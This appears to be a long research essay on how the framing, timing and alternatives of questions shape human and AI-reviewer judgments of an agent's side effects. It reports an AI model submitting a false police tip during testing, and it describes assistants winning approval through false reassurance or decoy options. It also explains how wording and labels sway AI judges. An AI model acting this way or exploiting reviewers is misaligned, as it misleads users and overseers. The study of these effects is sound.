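The moment of asking also shapes what AI systems learn in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually collects ratings straight after a conversation, before the person has lived with the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared this with feedback given once the rater knows how things turned out. They distinguish two values that a rating might reflect:

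foresight value = the sum, over possible outcomes, of (how likely the person now thinks each is) × (its worth to that person)

hindsight value = the same sum, using a forecast of the outcomes that doesn't depend on what the AI told the person

Suppose a worker values losing nothing important at +1 and losing a needed file at −5, and the real chance of losing a needed file is 30%. Deleting the folder has a hindsight value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. If the assistant has assured the worker that the folder holds only junk, the worker may put the risk at 5%. The foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.7, and the worker rates the proposal highly. Training on these foresight ratings rewards the assistant for the reassurance, whether or not it was true. Training on hindsight ratings avoids this because the reassurance doesn't change the forecast.

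Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate feedback and one on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model, not people, supplied the feedback for both. Its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios used to check it. Two hundred people then each used one of the chatbots to choose a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the service after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

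| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

On the scale of actual benefit, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. Anyone who compared the chatbots only by their early ratings would have judged them equally good, although one was leading people into purchases that most buyers wanted to return.

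Applying this to side effects involves some extrapolation, because the chatbots gave advice and the shoppers made the decisions. Participants also finished in about five minutes, so they learned new facts but, unlike Stockholm's drivers, had no time to get used to a change. Ratings collected months after a deletion would reflect both what people had learned and how used to the change they had become. Hindsight and outcome bias could also make raters too harsh on a sound decision that ended badly.

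Feedback given after the outcome corrects only for what the rater sees. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, the chatbot trained this way recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable model, although a $770 one also had the required feature. The simulated customer learned that the purchase was suitable but not that the cheaper model was too, so the feedback would not have discouraged the chatbot from leaving it out. Similarly, a worker who rates a deletion after a month without problems may not know that a colleague in another office spent that month looking for one of the deleted files.

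### When the people affected find out last

Some side effects fall on people the assistant cannot ask. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

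The police objected even though they knew that no investigator had acted on the tip. In a statement, they referred to real victims and grieving families and called on technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. People tend to be more lenient when the outcome is harmless, so the objection suggests that the police minded the act itself. But an institution's public statement isn't a survey answer, and the police may have been concerned that a spam filter might miss the next false tip.

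Asking at any of the usual points would not have given the police a say before the form was submitted. A runtime prompt would have gone to whoever was running the test, and that person's approval would not have shown that the police would accept a false tip. Review afterwards did reach the police, but only because Anthropic found the submission and reported it. An operator who measured harm by counting complaints would have recorded no harm during those 81 days.

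To protect outsiders like these in advance, someone else has to set a rule on their behalf, such as a ban on submitting forms to live websites during tests. The rule also needs software to enforce it. Fortune reports that Anthropic disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

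## How the alternatives shown change objections

What an assistant shows alongside its question about the old shared folder can change the answer, even if the wording and timing stay the same. Another plan gives the worker something to compare the deletion with, and a list of possible concerns draws attention to the concerns it includes. Most of the evidence comes from shopping, jury awards and environmental surveys. The experiments closest to AI tested how people label tweets for training data, not how they judge side effects.

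### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Judging an option by itself is called separate evaluation, and judging it side by side with others is called joint evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed an explanation for why the same options can rank in opposite orders under the two methods. In one of his experiments, students said what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. Some students saw only one of two candidates, and others saw both.

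| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen alone | Salary when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |

Students know that a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 is excellent, but they don't know whether 10 programs is a lot. Someone who sees only one candidate therefore goes mainly by grades. Next to a candidate with 70 programs, 10 looks like very few, so experience counts for more. According to the evaluability hypothesis, comparison adds more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone than to those that are easy.

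People can also make sense of a number without a direct comparison if they know its range. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Students who had no information about the exam gave a score of 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 and a score of 1,400 an average of 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. In another experiment, people who saw two CD players together valued the one with better sound above the one that held more discs, but the preference reversed when people saw only one of them. The reversal disappeared when people knew the usual range of the figure for sound distortion.

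Suppose the assistant reports that deleting the folder will free 40 gigabytes and that no backup exists. The worker may not know whether 40 gigabytes is a lot, but a missing backup is clearly bad, so the worker refuses. If the assistant also offers to compress other files, which would free only 4 gigabytes, 40 looks like a lot and the worker may agree. If compression would free 38, the worker has little reason to choose deletion for 2 more gigabytes. The worker could feel the same about the files in all three cases.

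### Harms compared with others of their kind

People usually judge a thing by comparing it with others of its kind. They call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue that people judge harms the same way, so a bad case of fraud can provoke as much outrage as a moderate case of injury.

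They tested this with 1,035 Texans who were eligible for jury service. Each person read about a company's misconduct and decided how severely to punish it, either by rating the punishment or by setting punitive damages, a payment meant to punish rather than compensate. Participants then compared that case with one of a different kind and judged the second case in the same way. In one pair, one case involved a child who needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed, and the other involved a leasing agency that bought repainted cars sold as new.

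For the three cases of physical injury, the median award averaged $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Order alone can't explain the rise, because some people judged the financial cases second, and awards in those cases did not change significantly. The same pattern appeared when people said how much they would give to causes such as cancer research and protecting coral reefs.

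People sometimes choose cleaner air over a consumer good, such as a better computer, but put a higher price on the good. These reversals are harder to interpret because two things differ between the tasks: whether people see the improvements together, and whether they choose or name a price. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, attribute the reversals to the second difference. They argue that people give extra weight to the most important consideration when choosing, and to whatever is easily expressed in money when naming a price. Hsee and colleagues add that choosing a video recorder over cleaner air for a whole city may feel selfish. The jury experiment is better evidence about the effect of comparison because people answered on the same scale each time.

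If AI side effects work the same way, an annotator who scores incidents one at a time may compare a deleted folder with other deletions and a leaked medical record with other leaks. Both could get 6 out of 10 for severity. If the annotator saw the two incidents together, they might score the leak higher. A model trained on the separate scores would learn to treat the two as equally bad.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

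People can also overlook the size of a harm when they evaluate it on its own. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people in two shopping malls what they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, they offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The third group offered about 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

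The evaluability hypothesis predicts this result, because few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of dead waterfowl. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes the related problem that people often judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is on offer. Gregory and colleagues describe Toronto residents who would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. One explanation is that the residents were buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Gregory and colleagues think the residents may have had no amount of money in mind for either the small area or the whole province.

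The bird study became controversial partly because Exxon paid for it. The company commissioned the work after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to calculate damages. A finding that the surveys were unreliable would have helped Exxon. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the choice of topics or how the researchers carried out the work. Desvousges recalled that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

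The researchers excluded 350 of the 1,205 answers (29%), mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero as a protest. They report that other ways of cleaning the data did not substantively change the results. A more serious objection, raised by the economist Michael Hanemann in 1994, is that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to those descriptions would have seen three similarly small harms.

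Boyle also argued that the test was stricter than anything people face in a shop, where they can see the alternatives. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people valued several quantities of a good, and their answers depended much more on quantity. But some may have adjusted their answers just to look consistent, as may also happen when one person is asked the same question in two wordings.

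Economists still disagree about how common the problem is. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* answers critics who claimed there were few independent tests by counting more than 30 that gave different amounts to separate groups. A more recent survey, in Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its main analysis was ambiguous. The OECD notes that long-time critic Jerry Hausman called the whole method "hopeless" in 2012. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about a related test.

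The dispute is about amounts of money, so it can't settle how people would answer an assistant. But it gives operators a reason to check whether refusals rise with the size of a deletion. If one group of workers sees a request to delete 200 files and another sees one to delete 20,000, similar refusal rates wouldn't prove that the workers consider the two losses equally serious.

### What a list leaves out

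In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one covered reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and ended with a branch for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

Those who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed three branches, to which the first group had assigned a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. They hardly noticed what was missing, and they may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes.

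The experiment was about probabilities, but an assistant's list of concerns could have the same effect. Suppose the assistant asks a worker to tick any problem with deleting a folder: "still in use", "no backup" or "other". A worker who would have objected that other documents link to these files may not think of it, because "other" is a weak reminder, and the assistant would then record no objection. Similarly, an algorithm that chooses which features to ask about cannot ask about the links if its designers left them out of its description of the drive.

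An open question doesn't suggest answers, but people may forget things they care about. In a study published in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Only 2.4% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When the question listed those four problems, 60% picked one of them, even though they were told they could name another.

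That list was deliberately poor, and the open question gave the better picture. An open question did worse when Schuman and Scott asked about the most important events or changes of the past 50 years. Only 1.4% mentioned the invention of the computer, compared with about 30% who picked it from a list. People who were asked the open question were probably thinking of wars and politics. Similarly, someone asked "Do you have any concerns about this deletion?" may think of lost files but not broken links.

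Offering "don't know" changes the results too. Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a farm trade bill that few could have heard of. About 10% gave an opinion when the question mentioned the possibility of having none, compared with about 30% when it didn't. This supports Converse's suggestion that some people answer only because they are asked. But in 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that offering a no-opinion option didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and suggested that some people use it to avoid the effort of thinking. An assistant that gets a "don't know" must also either go ahead, which treats uncertainty as consent, or leave the folder alone, which treats it as an objection.

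### An extra option that nobody wants

Suppose the assistant offers two plans. Deleting the old shared folder would free 40 gigabytes and lose 600 files, while compressing other files would free 25 gigabytes and lose none. The assistant then adds a third plan, deleting a different folder, which would free 30 gigabytes and lose 900 files. This third plan is a decoy that nobody should want, because it would free less space and lose more files than deleting the shared folder.

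Most theories of choice imply that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular:

share choosing deletion from three plans ≤ share choosing deletion from two plans

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that decoys can break this rule. An option became more popular when the list included a similar but clearly worse one. A decoy like the one above would therefore make workers more likely to choose to delete the old folder.

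Later results cast doubt on how often this happens. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than another option and don't already have a strong preference. A request that lists gigabytes and file counts also describes the options in numbers, so a worker may be more vulnerable to the effect when reading those figures than when looking through the folder.

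People also tend to pick the middle of a range, which is called the compromise effect. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between cameras costing $170 and $240. When the choices also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one. Choosing the middle option may be sensible if shoppers assume that it suits a typical buyer. An AI assistant could exploit the same assumption by also offering to wipe the whole drive, which would make deleting one folder look moderate.

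*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversals seen when people judged two options together rather than separately. Results from two-option experiments may therefore not predict what people do with a longer list.

### How screen layout changed annotators' labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task affects the data that AI systems learn from. They recruited 917 annotators to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each annotator one of five layouts.

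| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

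Annotators applied the fewest labels of both kinds on the single screen. They may have ticked one label and moved on, or seeing the two together may have led them to distinguish more sharply between hateful and merely offensive content. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed to test whether order mattered. In the last two layouts, annotators applied each label more often when it came in the first round, perhaps because they were tired or bored by the second.

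An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and others, which Kern and colleagues describe, also found that layout affected labels, but not always in the same direction. The single screen produced the most labels for offensive language (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on separate screens). Asking about hate speech first raised its share from 39.3% to 46.6%, a much larger effect than in the later study. A developer therefore can't correct for layout by adding a few points to one label.

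The differences carried over to AI models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on tweets marked offensive and accuracy on the rest, ranged from 77.2% for models trained on the single screen's labels to 80.2% for those trained on labels from two screens with offensive language first. The lower score doesn't mean the single screen's labels are wrong, because the test labels also came from annotators, and four-fifths of them came from the other layouts.

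Participants in this experiment did not judge side effects. But a developer who asks annotators to mark an agent's action as "harmful", "careless", both or neither must also choose between using one screen and using two, and could get fewer reports of harm with one.

### Three plans and the option of doing nothing

Suppose 100 workers see the question "Should I delete the old shared folder, yes or no?" and 45 say no. Another 100 choose between deleting the folder, compressing other files overnight and moving the folder to slower storage. Only 20 choose deletion. Counting the other 80 as objecting to deletion would be a mistake, because many may find it acceptable but prefer another plan.

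The yes/no question leaves out what will happen if the worker refuses, so workers have to guess. Two workers who feel the same about the folder may give opposite answers because one assumes the assistant will find space some other way and the other expects the drive to fill up by Friday.

The question could include the baseline as a fourth option: "Do nothing. The drive will be full on Friday and nobody will be able to save new files." If 10 workers choose this, they prefer a full drive to any of the three plans. We still wouldn't know whether the workers who chose compression would have accepted deletion. Naming the baseline may also make it more attractive. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when it was described as the status quo.

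Training on comparisons has the same gap. If an annotator prefers a transcript in which an agent deleted one folder to one in which it deleted two, the agent's developers can't tell from that preference whether the annotator would have accepted either deletion.

### Whether comparison improves judgment

Seeing the alternatives sometimes clearly improves people's judgment. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a larger set that contained the same 24, another 7 intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which was the better choice because nobody has to use the broken pieces.

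It is harder to tell whether comparison improves moral judgments. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley to save several people but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it to save the same number. In 2018 Netta Barak-Corren and colleagues reported that people who considered both dilemmas together relied less on whether the harm was intended and more on how much harm each action would do. Their judgments became more consistent, but someone who believes it is wrong to use a person as a means would say they became worse. The order of such dilemmas can also affect people's answers, even among philosophers.

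Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 study of a dispute between neighbours in which people cared less about equal treatment when they compared settlements side by side. In the comparison, 75% found it more acceptable to receive $600 while the neighbour got $800 than for both to get $500. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. The comparison made the extra $100 obvious, but that doesn't prove that people gave inequality too much weight in the separate ratings. Sunstein's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) asks whether either way of judging is reliable.

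Hsee and colleagues think it is usually better to compare options, except when people will later experience the chosen one by itself. A shopper may choose ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better than the pair next to them, then never notice the difference at home and dislike the look every day. A worker might choose to delete files rather than compress them because deletion frees 5 more gigabytes. Months later, nobody will notice the extra space, but a colleague may find that a file is missing.

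A comparison helps the worker decide when it explains a consequence that would otherwise mean little, such as how much space the drive needs. Showing the usual range for a figure can also do this, without a second plan. A comparison is less helpful when it magnifies a difference that won't matter later, and decoys add no information about the original plans' consequences.

Who picks the alternatives also matters. Sunstein and colleagues favour wider comparisons in principle, but they advise against simply showing jurors other cases, because whoever selected the cases could push awards up or down. An assistant that learned to win approval through soft wording could also win it by showing plans that make a deletion look mild, even if it described every plan accurately.

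## Whether expertise, reflection or AI reviewers remove the effects

If people hold objections before anyone asks, a question's wording and timing should have less effect on those who know the subject, think hard or have made the same decision many times. If people instead form objections while answering, the effects should persist wherever they have no settled view, even among clever people. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis more narrowly predicts that the effects shrink with practice whose results people see, rather than with general knowledge. A fair test therefore needs people who have practised the same decision and seen the results.

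### Doctors choosing a cancer treatment

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read the statistics as survival and others as mortality:

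| | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, per 100 patients | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five | All live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five |
| Mortality, per 100 patients | 10 die during or soon after surgery, 32 within one year and 66 within five | None die during treatment, 23 die within one year and 78 within five |

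In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of respondents chose radiation when given survival figures, compared with 44% when given mortality figures. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Both versions count outcomes among exactly 100 patients, so readers have less reason than in the disease problem to take the numbers as minimums.

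Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. According to Statistics.com's *Puzzle*, 84% of the doctors chose surgery after reading about survival, compared with 50% after reading about mortality.

These doctors had expertise but little practice at this decision. A doctor may wait years to learn how a patient fares, and never sees how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. The doctors were also deciding about an imaginary illness. Siminoff and Fetting's *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* studied how 100 patients and physicians made real decisions about breast cancer treatment, and found no significant link between how outcomes were described and the treatment chosen. Framing may matter less when the illness is real, but the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar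 ways, which left few differences to compare.

### Philosophers and familiar dilemmas

Philosophers seem to be about as easily swayed by wording as other highly educated people. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone answered two versions of the disease problem, one of them rewritten as a nuclear accident. On the version they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when the options described people saved. In the other group, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

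The order of the trolley cases mattered too. The share of people who rated diverting the trolley the same as pushing a man in front of it was 24% when they read about diverting first and 45% when they read about pushing first. Order affected philosophers at least as much as the others. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave the same rating to diverting the trolley and to pushing or dropping someone in front of it rose from 26% to 56% when the order was reversed.

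An earlier study by the same researchers, published in 2012, also found that order affected philosophers as much as other academics. It seemed to influence their principles too. Of the philosophers who considered the diverted trolley first, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, compared with 46% of those who considered it later. The difference didn't reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%.

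Reflection made no difference either. In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long as the rest, but wording and order affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew about framing effects, claimed expertise in them or said they already had a stable opinion on such problems. These subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people hold their objections before they are asked, because someone can sincerely report a settled opinion and still give an answer that depends on the wording.

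Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people are typically puzzled when they notice that their own answers conflict. Even after rereading both versions, they still want the certain option when it is described as saving lives and the gamble when the certain option is described as costing lives, yet they also want to be consistent. Like the student in Lichtenstein's interview about bets, they don't give up either answer.

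Experts could also be responding sensibly to what the wording suggests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt Mandel's version of this idea, that readers take "200 saved" to mean at least 200. If that were the cause, the wording should have mattered as much in the second problem as in the first, but people's second answers moved towards the choice that the first wording had encouraged. However, some participants may have recognised the problem and tried to match their earlier answer, so this doesn't rule out Mandel's explanation.

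Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* nevertheless defends the standard methods of ethics against those findings. Philosophers get plenty of practice with thought experiments but no feedback, because the cases have no real outcomes to check their judgments against.

### Traders who see the results

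Dealers in collectables do get feedback, because a bad swap costs them money. In an experiment reported in 2003, the economist John List gave each participant at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have received the souvenir they liked less and swapped it. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. Ordinary visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like the dealers.

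People who don't mind parting with things may be more likely to become dealers. List addressed this in a 2011 study, in which randomly chosen people gained extra trading experience and became less reluctant to swap. This is some of the best evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis. But as with the market experiments on bets, the dealers may only have learned a rule, such as treating every item as stock.

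The benefit may not carry over to unfamiliar decisions. In 2005 Michael Haigh and List gave professional futures and options traders a simple betting game. People usually bet less in such games when they see the result of every round than when they see several rounds combined. The traders showed this pattern more strongly than students did, despite years of trading experience.

### Advice, opposing descriptions and discussion

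In an experiment on the disease problem published in 2001, the political scientist James Druckman told some participants which political party backed each programme. The effect of wording shrank, and in some cases disappeared. Those participants may have answered both wordings alike because they trusted the same party, rather than because they had found their own view of the programmes. A worker who reads "The IT department recommends this deletion" could become consistent in the same way.

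Another of Druckman's experiments that year tested competing frames. Roughly two-thirds of people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and roughly a quarter when they read about deaths. When the description gave both, a little under half chose it.

In 2004 Druckman compared people who read only one description of a problem with people who also read the opposite description or discussed the problem in groups. Reading the opposite description largely removed the effect of the wording, and so did talking to people who had read it. Talking only to people who had read the same description reduced the effect less.

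Druckman's results fit two explanations, so they don't settle which is right. One is that the opposing description corrects a biased question. The other is that it gives everyone the same considerations to build an answer from, as in Zaller and Feldman's model.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, spends a day or more discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the survey again. In eight such polls for Texas electricity companies between 1996 and 1998, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

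In a 2002 poll near New Haven, Connecticut, the organisers randomly varied which of two topics people discussed first. Discussion changed opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, but it hardly changed opinions about expanding the local airport, a familiar controversy. People seem to have already made up their minds about the airport while still forming a view on revenue sharing.

Deliberative polls can't show whether discussion removes wording effects, because they normally use the same wording before and after. To find out, organisers would have to give random halves of the sample different wordings at the end.

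### Practice with feedback

| People | Practice with feedback on that decision | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors choosing a cancer treatment | Little | No smaller than among patients |
| Philosophers judging thought experiments | None | No smaller than among other academics |
| Futures traders playing a new betting game | Little, since the game was new | Larger than among students |
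| Dealers swapping souvenirs | A lot | Mostly disappeared |
| Druckman's participants | None, but some got advice or both descriptions | Shrank or disappeared |
| Deliberative poll participants | None, but they got information and discussion | Not tested, though opinions changed |

The pattern fits Plott's hypothesis better than the idea that intelligence or training protects people, but it rests on few cases. The dealers' experiment also tested whether they would give up something they owned, while the doctors and philosophers were tested on wording. Practice may remove reluctance to swap but not sensitivity to descriptions.

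Few office workers get the dealers' kind of feedback, because a complaint about a deletion may reach someone else months later.

### When a model reviews the action

Companies such as Anthropic now let language models review some actions in people's place, partly because a model doesn't get tired after fifty requests. But models learn from human writing and may pick up human sensitivity to wording. None of the following experiments had a model approve or refuse an agent's side effects, so they are evidence about models in general rather than about AI reviewers.

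Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a voting game. Players who pick A always survive, while players who pick B die unless about half of all players pick B. One version stresses the individual's survival, and the other stresses that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

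| Family (number of models) | Chose B, individual version | Chose B, group version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% |

The change was statistically significant in every family except DeepSeek. Wang and Zhang treat the versions as logically equivalent, but only the individual version states that anyone who picks A will survive. Readers of the group version have to infer this, so some of the 64.5-point gap may come from the missing information.

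Reasoning may reduce the effect. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% when models produced visible reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% when they did not. Wang and Zhang call this comparison exploratory, and the models that reasoned may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Decisions that depend on values

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote each scenario to emphasize different values. For example, a post with "harmful ideology" was redescribed as either "unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". They also measured how often a model changed its decision after an ordinary paraphrase, a baseline that many studies of framing lack.

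| Model | Changed its decision after a paraphrase | Changed it after value-laden rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 47% |

About a fifth of decisions changed even when the new wording had no slant. The additional changes under slanted wording are not all framing effects in the strict sense, because calling a post "unsafe for people" is a different claim from calling it "a contested idea". The researchers also designed each slanted version to push against the model's original choice, so everyday rewording would probably change fewer decisions.

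Telling the models to be objective made their decisions less consistent. Across all types of reframing, Llama changed its decision 51% of the time, up from 29%. Random choices between two options would change half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than making the model more sensitive to slant. Prompting the models to reason before deciding also made them less consistent. This contrasts with Wang and Zhang's result, perhaps because these small models weren't trained to reason at length.

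### Larger and newer models

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The models answered questions about legal, financial and medical cases, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" They got 52% to 61% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 50% for always answering yes. Every model got at least one version of each case wrong.

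That last standard is severe. Each case had about 63 yes/no versions, so a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 0.99⁶³ = 53% of cases. On multiple-choice questions, larger models did better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got every version right in 5% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 31%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.)

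*DeFrame* (2026) also finds that framing gaps generally shrink as models grow, though not in every setting. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse when they tested the same large Llama, which changed its decision 86% of the time, so a larger model is not necessarily less affected by framing.

These studies don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would behave differently. Kim and colleagues tested no closed models and none trained to reason on the legal, financial and medical questions. Hwang and colleagues included two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which changed 31% and 41% of their decisions after value-laden rewording, but both are small and now outdated. Wang and Zhang tested a broader sample but reported results by model family, which mixes the newest models' answers with those of older ones.

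### Hints that reviewers take

Developers use language models as judges to score other models' work or settle disagreements between agents. For *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers tried two equivalent sets of instructions for such judges on 10 questions, 20 times each. The majority verdict differed between the two sets on several questions. An operator can therefore introduce a wording effect through the reviewer's instructions, even if every agent describes its actions in the same way.

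*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two responses changed how often GPT-4o picked the first one by 18 percentage points. The AI judges almost never mentioned such labels in their written reasons, so an operator who reads a reviewer's explanation may not learn what swayed it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier score also makes a judge's score less independent. If the same holds for approvals, a second reviewer adds less protection when it has seen the first one's verdict.

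### Consistent and correct

A reviewer that gives the same verdict under every wording can still be wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 folders contain only junk and the other 50 contain something useful. A reviewer that approves every deletion is consistent but loses all 50 useful folders. Another reviewer misjudges 10 folders when the request says "delete" and a different 10 when it says "clear out". It changes its verdict on 20 folders, but it is right about 90 under either wording.

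In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found a consistent error in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. They asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev got the classic version of this puzzle right in all 500 responses, but got an adapted version wrong in all 500, with average confidence of about 95%. Changing the order of the options never changed its choice. The classic version may have been in Jev's training data. If so, familiar puzzles, including the disease problem, are a poor test of an AI reviewer.

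Framing also changed Jev's probabilities on the disease problem much more than its choices. Describing the outcomes as losses rather than gains raised the probability it gave the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points, but it still picked the certain option in 97% of responses, compared with 100% for gains. This matters if software acts on the probability. If an operator automatically allows deletions at 80% or above, a shift from 83% to 77% sends the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same.

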